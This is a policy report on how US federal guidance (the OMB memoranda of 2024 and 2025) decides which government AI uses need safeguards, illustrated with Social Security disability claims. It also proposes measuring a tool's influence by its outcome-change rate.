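# Tiered safeguards for government AI: degree of automation, effects on rights, and opt-outs

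## How agencies use AI and why safeguards need a trigger

Tiered safeguards for government AI are duties on public agencies, such as testing a system or hearing appeals against its results, that increase in steps with the risk of each use. The alternative is a single threshold test, under which agencies must apply either every safeguard to a use or none. The choice matters because agencies use AI for very different work. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) mentions US federal systems that detect invasive bullfrogs and others that assess veterans' risk of suicide. Many safeguards suited to assessing suicide risk would be unnecessary for detecting bullfrogs.

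US agencies outside defence and intelligence reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the growth over 2024 at 105%, while FedScoop puts it at nearly 70%, which implies a higher count for 2024. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* lists only 1,040 of the uses as in operation, with 1,479 still at the pre-deployment stage. Agencies placed 445 of the 3,611, about one in eight, in the category that requires the federal safeguards. This report examines how governments should decide which uses need safeguards, and whether a single threshold is enough.

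### One disability claim, step by step

A warehouse worker with a spinal injury who claims disability benefits from the Social Security Administration (SSA) must have an impairment that prevents substantial work and that will last at least twelve months or end in death. A state office makes the first determination. If it denies the claim, the worker can ask for a reconsideration, then a hearing before an administrative law judge, then a review by SSA's Appeals Council. Officials ask, in a fixed order, whether the claimant is already doing substantial work, whether the impairment is severe and will last long enough, and whether it matches one of roughly 200 listed impairments. If it does not match, they ask whether the claimant can still do past work, or other work that exists in significant numbers. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) puts the typical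 lifetime value of a successful claim at around $270,000, plus Medicare health coverage.

Agencies could use AI at several points in this process. A comment letter from Stanford RegLab (2023) lists character recognition, document search and summary, ordering the queue, and checking draft decisions for errors. Agencies could also use AI to make the decision itself.

Optical character recognition turns scanned pages into text that a computer can search. The US Postal Service began adopting it in 1965. Its mistakes are usually trivial, but some can affect later steps in a case. If the software misreads the year on a treatment note, a two-year impairment may look shorter than the twelve months the law requires for disability benefits. If it turns a page into gibberish, that page won't appear in later searches. An examiner can catch either mistake by opening the original image, but only if something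 prompts them to check.

Search and summary tools come next, and they are appealing because the files are so large. One person's medical records can exceed 1,000 pages, around 80% of them unstructured, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), written by a task force on AI in disability benefits. Some state examiners use IMAGEN, an SSA tool that analyses the text of these records to find and organise key medical evidence. If it brings up forty pages but misses the surgeon's note on how long the worker can stand, the examiner still makes the decision, but may get it wrong even after reading everything on the screen in good faith.

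The task force describes a less direct way to reach the same result. A tool may look only for evidence that supports an award, and an examiner may then treat finding none as a reason to deny the claim. Nobody knows how many denials rest on an absence of supporting evidence. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation uncritically, adds to the risk. The task force warns that this bias may be slight while staff are still testing a tool and grow later, when overworked examiners have stopped checking. AI can also affect the evidence before SSA receives it, and safeguards on the agency's own tools would not cover a hospital's software. In April 2026 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held a workshop for SSA on AI in medical records.

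The order in which an agency handles cases can harm applicants by making some of them wait longer. Glaze and colleagues describe two experiments with that order in SSA's appeals office. In one, staff grouped similar pending cases so that they could work through related legal issues together. In the other, a statistical model used case-management data to estimate each case's chance of an award, and the office generally took the likeliest awards first. The office kept the estimates from adjudicators so as not to sway them. The model marked about 10% of cases as likely awards, when the average rate of fully favourable decisions was 2.5 to 3%. An error of that kind changes who waits but does not turn an award into a refusal. Between 2008 and 2019, nearly 110,000 applicants died before they received a final decision on appeal.

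Some claimants may also wait longer than others for reasons that have little to do with need. SSA's Quick Disability Determination model speeds up new claims that look likely to succeed, and most of the claims it selects involve cancer. A contractor found that Black and Hispanic people were underrepresented among the selected claimants, but did not determine whether the model was biased.

At the hearing stage, staff can run a draft decision through Insight, software that checks the text for about 30 kinds of quality problems. It compares the draft with SSA's records, so it can flag an age-related rule that does not fit the claimant's date of birth. Insight does not propose an outcome, and SSA trains staff to treat its alerts as a starting point for their own analysis. Even so, a writer could weaken a sound finding in response to a false alert, and a busy judge could take a clean result to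 mean that a flawed draft is fine. Appeals analysts also use Insight before recommending whether to affirm, modify, reverse or send back a judge's decision (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2019). In SSA's internal studies, using Insight was associated with better work. Glaze and colleagues, one of whom helped run the office that built it, concede that formal evaluations have been limited.

AI could also be used in the decision itself, to draft the reasons, recommend an outcome, or issue the outcome without human involvement. SSA told the task force that it might use generative AI to help write determinations. Some states have gone much further in Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, by using algorithms to allocate home-care services, in some cases with little or no human involvement. A mistake at this stage leads directly to a refusal. The claimant can appeal,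 but appeals are slow and many people drop out. Human decisions are not a high standard to match. The task force estimates that 48% of the initial denials that claimants appeal end in an award, though some of those reversals will reflect new evidence rather than an error in the first decision.

### Why volume matters

Lawyers call a decision an adjudication when an official applies general rules to the facts of one case to settle what a particular person receives or owes. A regulation sets the terms for everyone it covers. Agencies adjudicate on a large scale. The Social Security Administration processed 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*. Stanford RegLab also counts more than 600,000 patent applications and 700,000 tax audits a year, and over 200,000 unemployment insurance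 applications a week.

At that scale, an error that affects 1% of disability claims touches about 23,000 people a year, and if it comes from shared software, it may affect the same kind of claimant every time. A safeguard that adds ten minutes of staff time to each claim would take more than 380,000 hours a year, and a case at the hearing level already takes 265 days on average. Protecting one claimant can therefore lengthen the wait for others, so the rules have to specify which uses of AI justify the added time.

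### What an OMB memorandum is

For US federal agencies, those rules come mainly from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that carries out the President's policies for the internal running of government. OMB regularly issues memoranda telling agencies how to buy and manage technology. It issued one on AI use in March 2024, under President Biden, and replaced it in April 2025, under President Trump.

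Under the memoranda, an agency using AI in a defined category must carry out a set of minimum practices or stop using the system until it complies. A Chief AI Officer in each agency oversees this and can grant waivers. Friedler and Selbst find that the 2025 memorandum dropped much of the earlier concern with bias and equity but kept most of the structure, including the rule that an agency must comply or stop. Friedler contributed to the 2024 version while at the White House, so she has some stake in its survival, but that rule appears in both documents.

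OMB's authority comes partly from Congress. The *AI in Government Act of 2020* required OMB's Director to issue a memorandum on AI to the head of every agency within 270 days. That deadline passed in September 2021 with no memorandum. In December 2022, Congress followed with the Advancing American AI Act (in the notes to *Title 40* of the U.S. Code), which told OMB to consult experts on privacy and civil rights, among others, when it drafted the guidance. The act also directed OMB to require each agency, for five years, to keep an inventory of its AI uses and publish it as far as practicable. It exempts the intelligence agencies entirely and exempts the Department of Defense from the inventory requirement.

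The same act directed OMB to consider the principles in Executive Order 13960, which President Trump had signed in December 2020 (Federal Register, 2020). The order lists nine principles, to be applied through OMB guidance, including that government AI should be accurate, understandable and regularly monitored. It also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. The warehouse worker therefore could not sue SSA for breaching the order, and would have to rely on other law or on the agency's own compliance. President Biden's order of October 2023 also directed OMB to write minimum practices for uses that affect rights or safety. President Trump revoked that order when he returned to office, but the two statutes remained.

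The Social Security Administration (SSA) now publishes a strategy, a compliance plan and an inventory under the 2025 memorandum. They appear under the title *Super intelligence at Social Security* because the agency has adopted "super intelligence" as its name for AI. By AI Analytics' count, SSA lists 33 uses and treats nine of them as subject to the safeguards.

### One threshold or several tiers

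OMB's memoranda apply a single threshold test to each use of AI. Broadly, the agency asks whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. If so, the agency must follow every minimum practice that its Chief AI Officer hasn't waived. Otherwise, none of the practices are required, though other laws on privacy or discrimination still apply.

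Under tiered safeguards, the agency assigns each use to a level, and the duties increase with each level. Character recognition in the disability file might require only an accuracy test. The evidence summary might also require regular comparison with full files, to find what it leaves out. A system that refused claims by itself might require all of that, plus an impact assessment, independent review and a quick route to a human decision-maker. When the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published its first draft, it asked in its *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023) whether the minimum practices set a baseline "applicable across all agencies and all such uses of AI."

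Safeguard tiers can be based on two factors that vary independently. The degree of automation is how much of a decision the system makes. The effect on rights is how much the person concerned could lose in money, liberty, services or legal status.

| | Minor effect on rights | Serious effect on rights |
|---|---|---|
| Low automation: an official decides | Software suggests free campsites to a park clerk, who issues the permit | Software summarises medical evidence for an examiner, who decides a disability claim |
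| High automation: the system decides | A postal machine reads the address on a letter and routes it | A state system sets a disabled person's home-care hours and no official reviews the result |

Some tools do not fit in a single cell. The queue model fully automates the order of cases but leaves the outcome of every claim to a person, so its degree of automation depends on whether the order or the outcome counts as the decision. A tool can also change cells when an agency changes how it uses the output. A score that speeds up likely awards would belong in the same cell as the home-care system if SSA began to refuse claims with low scores automatically.

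The main dispute is about assistive tools in high-stakes programmes, since few people would object to strict safeguards for the home-care system or light ones for the mail sorter. A broad trigger covers any AI output that has some bearing on a benefit, so character recognition in a disability file would require the same consultation, notice and opt-out as an automatic refusal. Stanford RegLab made this objection to OMB's 2023 draft, and the burden would fall on claimants as well as officials if it kept a slow paper process in place. A narrow trigger covers only systems that come close to deciding. The evidence summary could then be exempt from every duty because an examiner signs the decision, even if the examiner read only the summary. A narrow trigger also gives agencies a reason to describe influential tools as mere aids. Moving a single threshold reduces one of these errors but increases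 the other. Tiers could reduce both, but only if agencies can measure a tool's influence well enough to assign it to the right tier.

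## How US guidance decides that an AI use affects rights

US agencies now apply the threshold in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21. That memo replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, which began as OMB's *AI in Government Memo draft for public review* (2023). OMB kept much of the wording from each version to the next.

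### Four questions about one eligibility tool

Suppose the Social Security Administration (SSA) builds a new tool for disability examiners. The software reads a claimant's medical file, compares it with the roughly 200 listed impairments, and reports a match, no match or an unclear result. The examiner still signs the decision. OMB does not set out a fixed order of steps, but to learn whether the tool needs safeguards under the 2025 memorandum, SSA has to answer four questions:

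1. Does the software count as AI?
2. Does the use appear on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses?
3. Does the software's output serve as a principal basis for a decision or action?
4. Does that decision have a legal, material, binding or significant effect on an interest that OMB protects?

If the answers to questions 1, 3 and 4 are yes, the use is high-impact whether or not it appears on the list. A listed use is presumed to be high-impact, but an agency can rebut that presumption.

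OMB borrows its definition of AI from a 2019 defence statute and adds that no system is too simple to qualify. The definition even covers logistic regression, a basic statistical formula that turns a few facts about a person into a probability. Friedler and Selbst note that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses such models to sort patients by health risk. But the definition excludes software "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules." The memorandum therefore covers SSA's tool if it learned to spot matches from past cases, but not if programmers wrote out every criterion by hand, even if the tool refuses claims automatically and no official ever looks at them.

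This exclusion appears in all three texts. Some commenters on the draft wanted OMB to name automated decision-making systems in the definition. OMB declined in its published reply, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), because such systems do not always use AI. That is true, but a rule that applies only to AI will miss purely rule-based systems, which can be fully automatic and can cause someone to lose a benefit.

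OMB's safeguards also do not apply to AI in national security systems, to the intelligence agencies, or to state governments that run programmes with federal money. Commenters asked OMB in 2023 to cover these state programmes, but OMB replied that federal financial assistance was outside the memorandum's scope. The safeguards therefore do not cover the state Medicaid systems that allocate home-care hours. SSA's tool is in scope because a federal agency developed it. The duties apply only to the function that relies on AI, so if the tool is part of a larger case-management system, SSA has no additional duties for the rest of that system.

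The 2025 list has 15 categories. One covers the adjudication of requests for critical federal benefits, along with continued eligibility, fraud detection and penalties. A tool that helps to decide disability claims seems to belong there. However, OMB introduces the list as covering AI "that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action," so SSA must also determine whether the tool serves as a principal basis for its decisions.

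OMB has never defined "principal basis" or given a numerical cut-off. The "a" in "a principal basis" suggests that an AI output can qualify alongside other important evidence. Whether the output of SSA's tool qualifies may depend on the result. A match can settle the claim, because examiners then skip the questions about work. If examiners accept most matches after a quick look, it is hard to deny that the output is a principal basis for the award. If the tool finds no match, the examiner moves on to those questions. The tool's result may still lead to a refusal if the software missed a listing that the claimant met, but an agency could argue that the later questions were the real basis for the refusal.

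An AI use can be high-impact even if an examiner signs off on the result. OMB states that a use can qualify "whether there is or is not human oversight." Both final memoranda also define the risks of AI broadly, including cases where AI merely informs a decision, where it takes no action in the background and nobody is notified, and where officials don't know how much it influenced them. But the minimum practices apply only when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision. OMB therefore requires none for an assistive tool that falls just short of that threshold, though it accepts that such a tool can cause harm.

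SSA can easily answer the fourth question, because the 2025 memorandum protects access to critical government resources and services. It also protects civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, health, safety, critical infrastructure, strategic assets, and access to education, housing, insurance, credit and employment. The answer for the same software can change with its use. OMB's example is a text-summarising program, which needs a very different assessment when staff use it on news articles than when they use it to review applications for veterans' benefits.

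### From "a basis" to "a principal basis"

The test for whether an AI use affects rights narrowed in stages, all under President Biden. Many of the safeguards in the 2024 memorandum came from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a white paper that his science office published in October 2022. Friedler and Selbst trace the connection by matching phrases between the two documents. The Blueprint applied to systems with the potential to "meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities or access to services. A year later, OMB's draft covered AI whose output served as "a basis" for a decision. The March 2024 memorandum changed that to "a principal basis," and the 2025 memorandum kept the phrase.

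OMB received 208 submissions on the draft. Some commenters thought its definitions were broad enough to cover innocuous uses, and OMB answered that it had adjusted "certain language" to clarify the intended scope. It did not mention the word "principal", which made the test stricter, or explain what the word was meant to exclude.

| | Draft, November 2023 | M-24-10, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 |
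|---|---|---|---|
| Required link between AI output and decision | "a basis" (rights only) | "a principal basis" | "a principal basis" |
| Categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact |
| Presumed uses | 11 for rights, 11 for safety | 14 for rights, 14 for safety | 15 in a single list |
| Influence that triggers the presumption | AI controls or "meaningfully" influences the outcome | AI controls or "significantly" influences the outcome | AI is a principal basis for the decision |
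| Who can rebut the presumption | Chief AI Officer, after a risk assessment | Chief AI Officer only, after a risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official," in writing |
| Minimum practices | 8 for both categories, 6 more for rights | 9 for both categories, 6 more for rights | 7 |
| Duty to notify the person affected | Yes, where practicable, if AI meaningfully influenced the decision | Yes, if AI resulted in an adverse decision | None |
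| Compliance deadline | 1 August 2024 | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

Other wording changes broadened some parts of the definitions and narrowed others. The draft counted effects on communities as well as individuals. The 2024 memorandum covered only decisions "concerning a specific individual or entity," so an agency could argue that forecasting crime by neighbourhood fell outside the definition, even though crime forecasting was on the presumed list. OMB dropped that phrase in 2025, so the argument is now weaker. The 2025 text is narrower on safety because it doesn't mention the climate or the environment, whereas the 2024 memorandum covered decisions that could harm either.

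### What OMB put on the lists and took off

When OMB revised the draft, it considered whether a federal agency was likely to use AI in a given way, whether the use was concrete enough for safeguards to work, and whether the list already covered it. For example, it added copying a person's voice or likeness without consent, and narrowed "government benefits or services" to "critical" ones. It also moved the lists to an appendix, where it could update them more easily. Some commenters wanted an exhaustive list instead of a definition, but OMB refused because risk depends so much on context. It also rejected a proposal for tiers.

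The 2025 list is about half as long as the two 2024 lists together. Some of the reduction came from removing duplicates, since medical devices and diagnoses had appeared on both earlier lists. But whole subjects were also dropped. Friedler and Selbst highlight the removal of voting infrastructure and of a long entry on education, which had covered cheating detection, admissions and eligibility for student aid. The new list also omits credit scoring, the selection of people for financial audits, emotion detection and recommendations about child custody. Its employment category now covers only federal jobs.

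A use that OMB took off the list can still be high-impact if it fits the definition. Under the 2024 memorandum, an agency that used AI to choose taxpayers for audit had to treat the model as rights-impacting or justify not doing so. Now the agency can decide that the model is not a principal basis for any significant decision, without having to rebut a presumption in writing. This change matters most in doubtful cases, where outsiders would most want to see the agency's reasoning.

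### The minimum practices

If SSA concludes that its matching tool is high-impact, the 2025 memorandum requires it to follow seven practices. Before launch, SSA must test the tool in a way that reflects expected real-world results. If a vendor won't share its code or data, the agency can send the system test queries and examine the outputs. SSA must also write an impact assessment that covers the tool's purpose, its benefits compared with the existing process, data quality, the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, and the costs. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the tool must comment on the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.

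The remaining practices apply while the tool is in use. SSA must monitor its performance, train examiners to interpret its results, and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. Claimants must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate," and users and the public must have a way to give feedback. An agency can extend its existing appeals process, and SSA already offers reconsideration, hearings and a further review, so the appeals practice might add little to what the warehouse worker has now.

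The requirements changed less than the drop from 15 practices to seven suggests. For example, OMB's 2024 memorandum listed independent evaluation as a separate practice, and the 2025 version includes it in the impact assessment. But other duties became weaker. Agencies previously had to review each use at least once a year and repeat the real-world testing. The 2025 version requires "periodic" review, "where feasible." OMB also removed an instruction not to use AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks, though agencies must still stop using a system if they can't mitigate its risks properly.

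The largest cut concerns fairness. Under the 2024 rules, agencies had to test whether rights-impacting AI performed significantly differently between demographic groups, and to mitigate any disparity that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. If they could not adequately address the risk of unlawful discrimination, they had to stop using the AI for decisions. The 2025 memorandum has no equivalent test, but directs agencies to monitor for adverse impacts, including any that may break civil rights law, and to record what the data contains about legally protected groups. For example, SSA's model for speeding up likely awards selected disproportionately few Black and Hispanic claimants. If the model was rights-impacting, the 2024 rules would have required SSA to test for differences in performance between those groups. Under the 2025 rules, SSA could more easily decide that no further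 action was needed unless someone suspected a legal violation.

Agencies must carry out testing and impact assessments, but the requirements for appeals and feedback apply only when or where "appropriate." OMB also reminds agencies that risk management should be proportionate to the risk of the intended use. AI uses that meet the same threshold can therefore carry somewhat different burdens in practice, but each agency decides how much they differ, and OMB gives no scale for deciding.

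### The duty to tell people

Under the 2023 draft, if SSA refused a claimant after the tool reported no match, and AI had meaningfully influenced that decision, SSA would have had to tell the claimant where practicable. In the 2024 memorandum, OMB narrowed the trigger to cases where the use of AI resulted in an adverse decision about a particular person, such as a denial of benefits, but dropped the words "where practicable." The notice had to include a way to contact the agency and, where applicable, information about the right to appeal. Agencies also had to give timely notice to people who dealt with a service that relied on AI and was likely to affect them.

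OMB removed both duties and the right to opt out in 2025. The inventory of AI uses is still public, so a claimant could look up the tool there, but would not learn whether anyone had used it on a particular file.

Commenters on the draft had disagreed about notice. Some wanted agencies to notify people before using AI on their cases, while others thought even the draft's version was too burdensome. OMB decided that one form of notice could not suit every kind of government decision, and pointed out that other laws on notice would still apply. Constitutional due process may still require an agency to tell someone about a refusal, but the letter could describe the medical evidence without mentioning that software had compared the file with the listings.

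This weakens the appeal right that OMB kept. A claimant who doesn't know about the tool cannot ask whether it overlooked a surgeon's note. The damage is greater if the reviewer sees the file through the same software, because a reviewer who starts afresh from the full file might find the note anyway.

### Determinations, waivers and pilots

An agency can rebut the presumption for a listed use by determining that the use does not meet the definition. Under the 2024 memorandum, only the Chief AI Officer could make this determination, and only with a documented risk assessment of the particular system and its context. The officer had to report the determination to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to certify each year that it was still valid.

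The 2025 memorandum requires much less. An "appropriate agency official" notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing, and OMB sees the document only if it asks. The memorandum does not require a risk assessment or a yearly check for these findings. The Chief AI Officer can reverse a finding at any time, and the agency must still publish a summary of each one with its justification, as far as law and government policy allow. For the matching tool, the head of a programme office might write that examiners read the whole file and treat a match as a reason to look again. Readers of the summary would have little way to check whether examiners worked that way.

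Agencies may not always publish a summary. Under the 2024 memorandum, any listed use in which AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome was presumed to be in the category, and an agency that disagreed had to explain why the AI was not a principal basis. The 2025 list begins with AI that already "serves as a principal basis," so an agency could reason that a merely influential tool was never on the list, leaving no presumption to rebut and no determination to publish. But the same memorandum requires written documentation whenever an agency finds that a use in a listed category does not meet the definition, which suggests that the presumption covers influential tools too. The text allows both readings, but the second makes better sense of the list, since a presumption that applies only after an agency has found a principal basis would have almost no effect.

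A waiver lets the agency omit one or more of the practices for a use that is still in the category. To grant one, the Chief AI Officer must find, from a written risk assessment, that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency publishes a summary. OMB added the annual certification and the public summaries in 2024, after commenters complained that the draft gave Chief AI Officers too much discretion.

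Under the 2025 guidance, SSA would need fewer steps to avoid all seven practices than to skip one. Skipping one, such as public feedback on the matching tool, would require a risk assessment, a personal decision by the Chief AI Officer and a report to OMB. SSA could avoid all seven if a less senior official found in writing that the tool is not a principal basis for decisions. That finding has to be defensible, and the Chief AI Officer can overrule it. Even so, an office that finds the safeguards inconvenient has a reason to dispute the classification first and ask for a waiver only if that fails.

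Pilots are a new, third route out of the minimum practices. The 2024 memorandum encouraged agencies to use pilots for the last stage of testing, but excused AI from the practices only in narrow circumstances, such as controlled tests. OMB now exempts a pilot if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies it and tracks it centrally. People who may interact with the AI should be able to opt in and out "when possible," with enough notice to make an informed choice, and the agency should follow the minimum practices where practicable. OMB sets no numerical limit on scale or duration. It is unclear whether a disability claimant "interacts" with software that only the examiner sees. If claimants do not, SSA could try the matching tool on real claims in one office without telling the people whose claims it affected.

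### Deadlines and what follows a breach

OMB first proposed that agencies comply by 1 August 2024. Many commenters thought this was too soon, and the final memorandum moved the deadline to 1 December 2024. An agency that could not meet the deadline for a particular use could ask OMB for an extension of up to one year.

President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order in January 2025, though according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the repeal did not address what agencies had already done under it. On 23 January he signed a further order, which gave OMB 60 days to revise the 2024 memorandum. OMB rescinded the memorandum on 3 April, about four months after its minimum practices fell due. The replacement gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following the new practices.

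An agency must "safely discontinue" any high-impact AI function that does not comply. SSA, for example, would have to switch off the matching tool and have examiners themselves compare files with the listings, while the rest of the case-management system kept running. The rule is strict, but its enforcement depends mostly on the agency's own officials. OMB can ask about compliance through the annual inventory, periodic reviews or separate requests. Commenters on the draft proposed that OMB also make agency budgets conditional on compliance, but OMB declined to commit to that.

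### How much changed between administrations

The administration presented the 2025 memorandum as a way to speed up adoption. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed a widening gap in the use of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes." Friedler and Selbst find a surprising degree of continuity with earlier guidance. The memorandum kept the definition of AI, the Chief AI Officers, the public inventories and the basic method of attaching minimum practices to certain uses.

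Friedler and Selbst identify two substantive shifts. The first is from protecting individual rights towards managing risk in general, which they see most clearly in the merger of the rights and safety categories, but also in the loss of notice and the opt-out. Testing and monitoring protect claimants as a group, but they don't give a particular claimant something to act on, as notice did. The second shift is away from equity. The words "equity" and "bias" have disappeared, and the remaining references to discrimination concern what is already unlawful. President Trump has also ordered the government to stop recognising disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal results even if nobody intended them. Friedler and Selbst consider that theory especially important for algorithms, because intent can rarely be proved when an algorithm produces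 the results.

The memorandum shrank from about 14,700 words in 2024 to 9,700 in 2025, but some of the cuts may not reflect a change in policy. Some seem intended only to shorten the document, and others removed teaching material that was less necessary the second time. The removal of the notice requirement is harder to explain as editing, because no other passage serves the same purpose. Still, the shift away from individual rights is incomplete, since the 2025 memorandum keeps human review and appeals.

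Friedler and Selbst also conclude that the two memoranda cover largely the same AI. That is a fair reading of the definitions, but coverage may differ more in practice, because OMB shortened the list of presumed uses and made the presumption easier to rebut. Two agencies with the same matching tool could apply the same definition and reach opposite results if they judged the tool's influence over their examiners differently.

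## What the degree of automation measures

Officials have no agreed unit for measuring a tool's influence. The closest thing to one is a ten-level engineering scale. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered it to designers as a basis for deciding what to automate and how far. The levels go back to Sheridan's work with William Verplank in the 1970s on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The table applies each level to the refusal of a disability claim.

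| Level | What the computer does | Refusing a disability claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The examiner works from the file alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists every finding the rules allow |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the two likeliest findings |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends a refusal |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The letter goes out when the examiner clicks "approve" |
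| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The letter goes out after two days unless the examiner stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | The letter goes out and the examiner receives a copy |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person only if asked | The examiner can look the refusal up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only when its own settings call for it | The examiner hears only about refusals that the software singles out |
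| 10 | Decides and acts without any person | No official sees the case |

The most important change comes between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, nothing happens to the claimant until a person approves it. From level 6 upwards, the refusal goes out without anyone's approval. The scale does not include the claimant. Parasuraman and colleagues had operators such as air traffic controllers in mind, and the person the computer informs at levels 7 to 9 is the operator. An agency could move from level 10 to level 7 by copying examiners in on its refusals, and claimants would notice no difference.

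Parasuraman and colleagues separate four stages that can be automated: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting on it. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can be high at one stage and low at another. One number is therefore not enough to describe a system that reads a file, analyses it and recommends a result. The wording of the ten levels fits the decision stage best, so the table below uses numbers only for that stage.

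| Step in a claim | Stage | Automation at that stage | Who issues the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character recognition | Acquiring information | High | Examiner |
| IMAGEN finds and organises medical evidence | Acquiring and analysing information | High for the search, moderate for the analysis | Examiner |
| A model scores claims for faster handling | Analysing information | High, and the score also sets the order of cases | Examiner |
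| Insight checks a draft decision | Analysing information | High, but level 1 for the decision | Judge |
| The hypothetical matching tool reports a listed impairment | Analysing information and selecting a decision | High for the analysis, level 4 for the decision | Examiner |
| A state algorithm sets home-care hours with no review | Selecting a decision and acting on it | Level 7 or above | The system |

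The model has limits as a guide for public agencies. Its main criterion for a level of automation is the effect on the operator's performance, while reliability and the harm from a bad outcome are secondary criteria. A benefits agency has good reason to reverse that order, because the claimant, not the examiner, is harmed when a valid claim is denied. The model may also predict behaviour poorly. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. If so, an agency that knows a tool's level of automation still has to watch how its examiners use it.

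### Signature, stage and effect

"Degree of automation" can refer to who issues the decision, at what stage the tool acts, or how often its output changes the outcome. An agency's procedures show who issues the decision, and the tool's design shows the stage at which it acts. The effect on outcomes is much harder to observe, but it comes closest to what people mean by influence.

The federal debate has produced several terms for AI's influence on a decision but no unit for measuring it. In its 2023 letter, Stanford RegLab asked OMB to limit its test to AI that serves as "the principal basis" for a decision, and its presumption to AI that would "control or substantially influence" the outcome. RegLab also asked what it meant for AI to influence an outcome "meaningfully", since some decisions, such as calculating a benefit amount, may come out the same whether a person or an AI system handles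 them.

Counting changed outcomes would supply a unit. The outcome-change rate is the share of cases that an agency decides differently with a tool's output than it would have decided without it:

outcome-change rate = cases decided differently ÷ all cases

"Without it" has to mean something definite, such as the same staff applying the same rules by the agency's ordinary manual process.

Two hypothetical systems each handle 10,000 cases a year. One is a payment calculator that works out monthly amounts from earnings records and issues them with no official involved. Clerks doing the same sums by hand would have made mistakes in 100 cases, so using the calculator changes the amounts in those 100 cases.

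The other system is an evidence tool that finds and summarises medical records for examiners, who sign every decision. Without the tool, the examiners would award 3,600 claims and refuse 6,400. With it, they refuse 500 of the claims they would have awarded, because the tool leaves out evidence. They also award 300 they would have refused, because the tool finds records they would have overlooked.

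| | Payment calculator | Evidence tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the decision | The system | An examiner |
| Stage | All four | Acquiring and analysing information |
| Outcomes that change | 100 | 800 |
| Outcome-change rate | 1% | 8% |
| Typical change | A corrected sum | A claimant gains or loses a whole award |

If safeguards depended on who signs the decision, they would apply to the calculator but not to the evidence tool, even though the evidence tool changes eight times as many outcomes and usually changes them more.

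A low error rate lasts only while the calculator works correctly. If a programmer enters the wrong formula, all 10,000 payments could be wrong even though the level of automation has not changed, and no clerk would see them before they went out. Full automation therefore justifies accuracy tests and monitoring even where the error rate is tiny.

A high rate does not prove harm either. Some of the 500 lost awards may have been for claims that the law did not allow, and the 300 new awards may all be correct. RegLab raised a related objection to OMB's draft, that if AI influences decisions by making them more accurate, it would be odd to demand more explanation for those decisions than for erroneous human ones. This objection would be strong if a high rate barred a tool from use, but it is weaker if a high rate only requires the agency to review a sample of the changed cases and find out how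 many were corrections.

### Estimating the rate

An agency can test how a tool affects decisions by assigning claims at random to examiners who have the tool and examiners who do not. It needs separate groups because the same examiner cannot decide the same claim afresh both ways. RegLab describes such a randomised test with claims examiners at the US Department of Labor. It also recommends comparing AI-assisted decisions with a representative set that officials made without AI, because individual notices and appeals are poor at correcting systematic errors.

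Comparing award rates would still miss most of the effect in the example. The evidence tool lowers the share of awards from 36% to 34%, a net difference of 200 outcomes, but it changes 800 outcomes because gains and losses partly offset each other. If they had balanced exactly, the award rate would not have changed at all. The difference in award rates is therefore only a minimum for the outcome-change rate.

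To find the rest, the agency could ask a second examiner to decide a sample of the same files without the tool. Examiners often disagree anyway, so it would also need pairs in which neither examiner uses the tool. If pairs with one examiner using the tool disagree in 20% of files and pairs without it disagree in 12%, the eight-point difference gives a rough idea of the tool's effect. This comparison takes staff time, and the agency would have to do it early. OMB requires realistic testing only for high-impact uses, but an agency would want the result before deciding whether a use is high-impact. A small pilot may be the most practical way to get it.

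### Hard cases

A queue model can do serious harm even if its outcome-change rate is zero. For example, it can delay a sound claim by eight months without changing the award. An agency that records only awards and refusals will miss this effect, though payment dates would show a change in almost every case. RegLab points out that the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how US agencies make rules and decisions, exempts matters of internal organisation from public consultation. That is a fair argument against consulting the public about a queue, but it does not make the delay trivial, so the measure should include payment dates.

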